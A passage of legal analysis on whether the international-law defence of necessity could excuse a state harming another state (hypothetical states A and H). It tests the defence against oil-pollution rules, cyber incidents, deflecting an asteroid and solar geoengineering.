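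The calculation of expected deaths uses the same quantities. States were willing to let each other use them for oil pollution because the danger was familiar. Everyone can see a tanker on the rocks, and engineers know roughly what its cargo will do. The convention also applies only on the high seas, and the measures it allows mainly damage a ship and its cargo. It shows that a balance can work when governments write the rules in advance, but a court can't use it to decide how many patients in H may lose treatment to protect people in A.

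Schaller proposes a similar framework for cyber incidents, perhaps starting as a political code of conduct because a binding treaty would take a long time to negotiate. The framework would place duties on the state that pleads necessity, such as consulting and exchanging information with the other state.

An asteroid on course for a city in A is a harder case. Suppose A launches a spacecraft to deflect it. If the push is too weak, the asteroid could hit a town in H instead. On the bar reading, A could not rely on necessity if that happened. On the balancing reading, it might, if the city had ten million people and the town 300. Many people who accept balancing in the case of hospital records would hesitate here, because A would be choosing who dies.

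The evidence, however, would be far better than for AI. Astronomers can calculate an orbit years ahead, so an asteroid could satisfy the ICJ's test for a distant but inevitable peril. Early estimates can still mislead, though. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 per cent, and within a week further observations had reduced it almost to zero. Intervening on the basis of the first figure would have been unnecessary. With years of warning, A would have time to plan the mission with H and the other countries along the possible line of impact, so it would struggle to show that acting alone was the only way.

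Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It might reduce heat deaths in many countries but weaken the rains that farmers in one of them depend on. Like H, the state that lost its rain would bear a serious harm for a benefit that others shared. But it would have more trouble than H proving its loss, because rainfall varies from year to year and a drought might have happened anyway, while H knows to the minute when its servers stopped.

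The spraying state would also struggle to meet the other conditions. Cutting emissions is a lawful alternative, though a slow one, and a large emitter has contributed to the warming it wants to escape. Necessity excuses a breach only while the peril lasts. A shutdown fits that limit because A can reverse it within days. Spraying would have to continue for decades, and if it stopped suddenly, temperatures would climb back within a few years.
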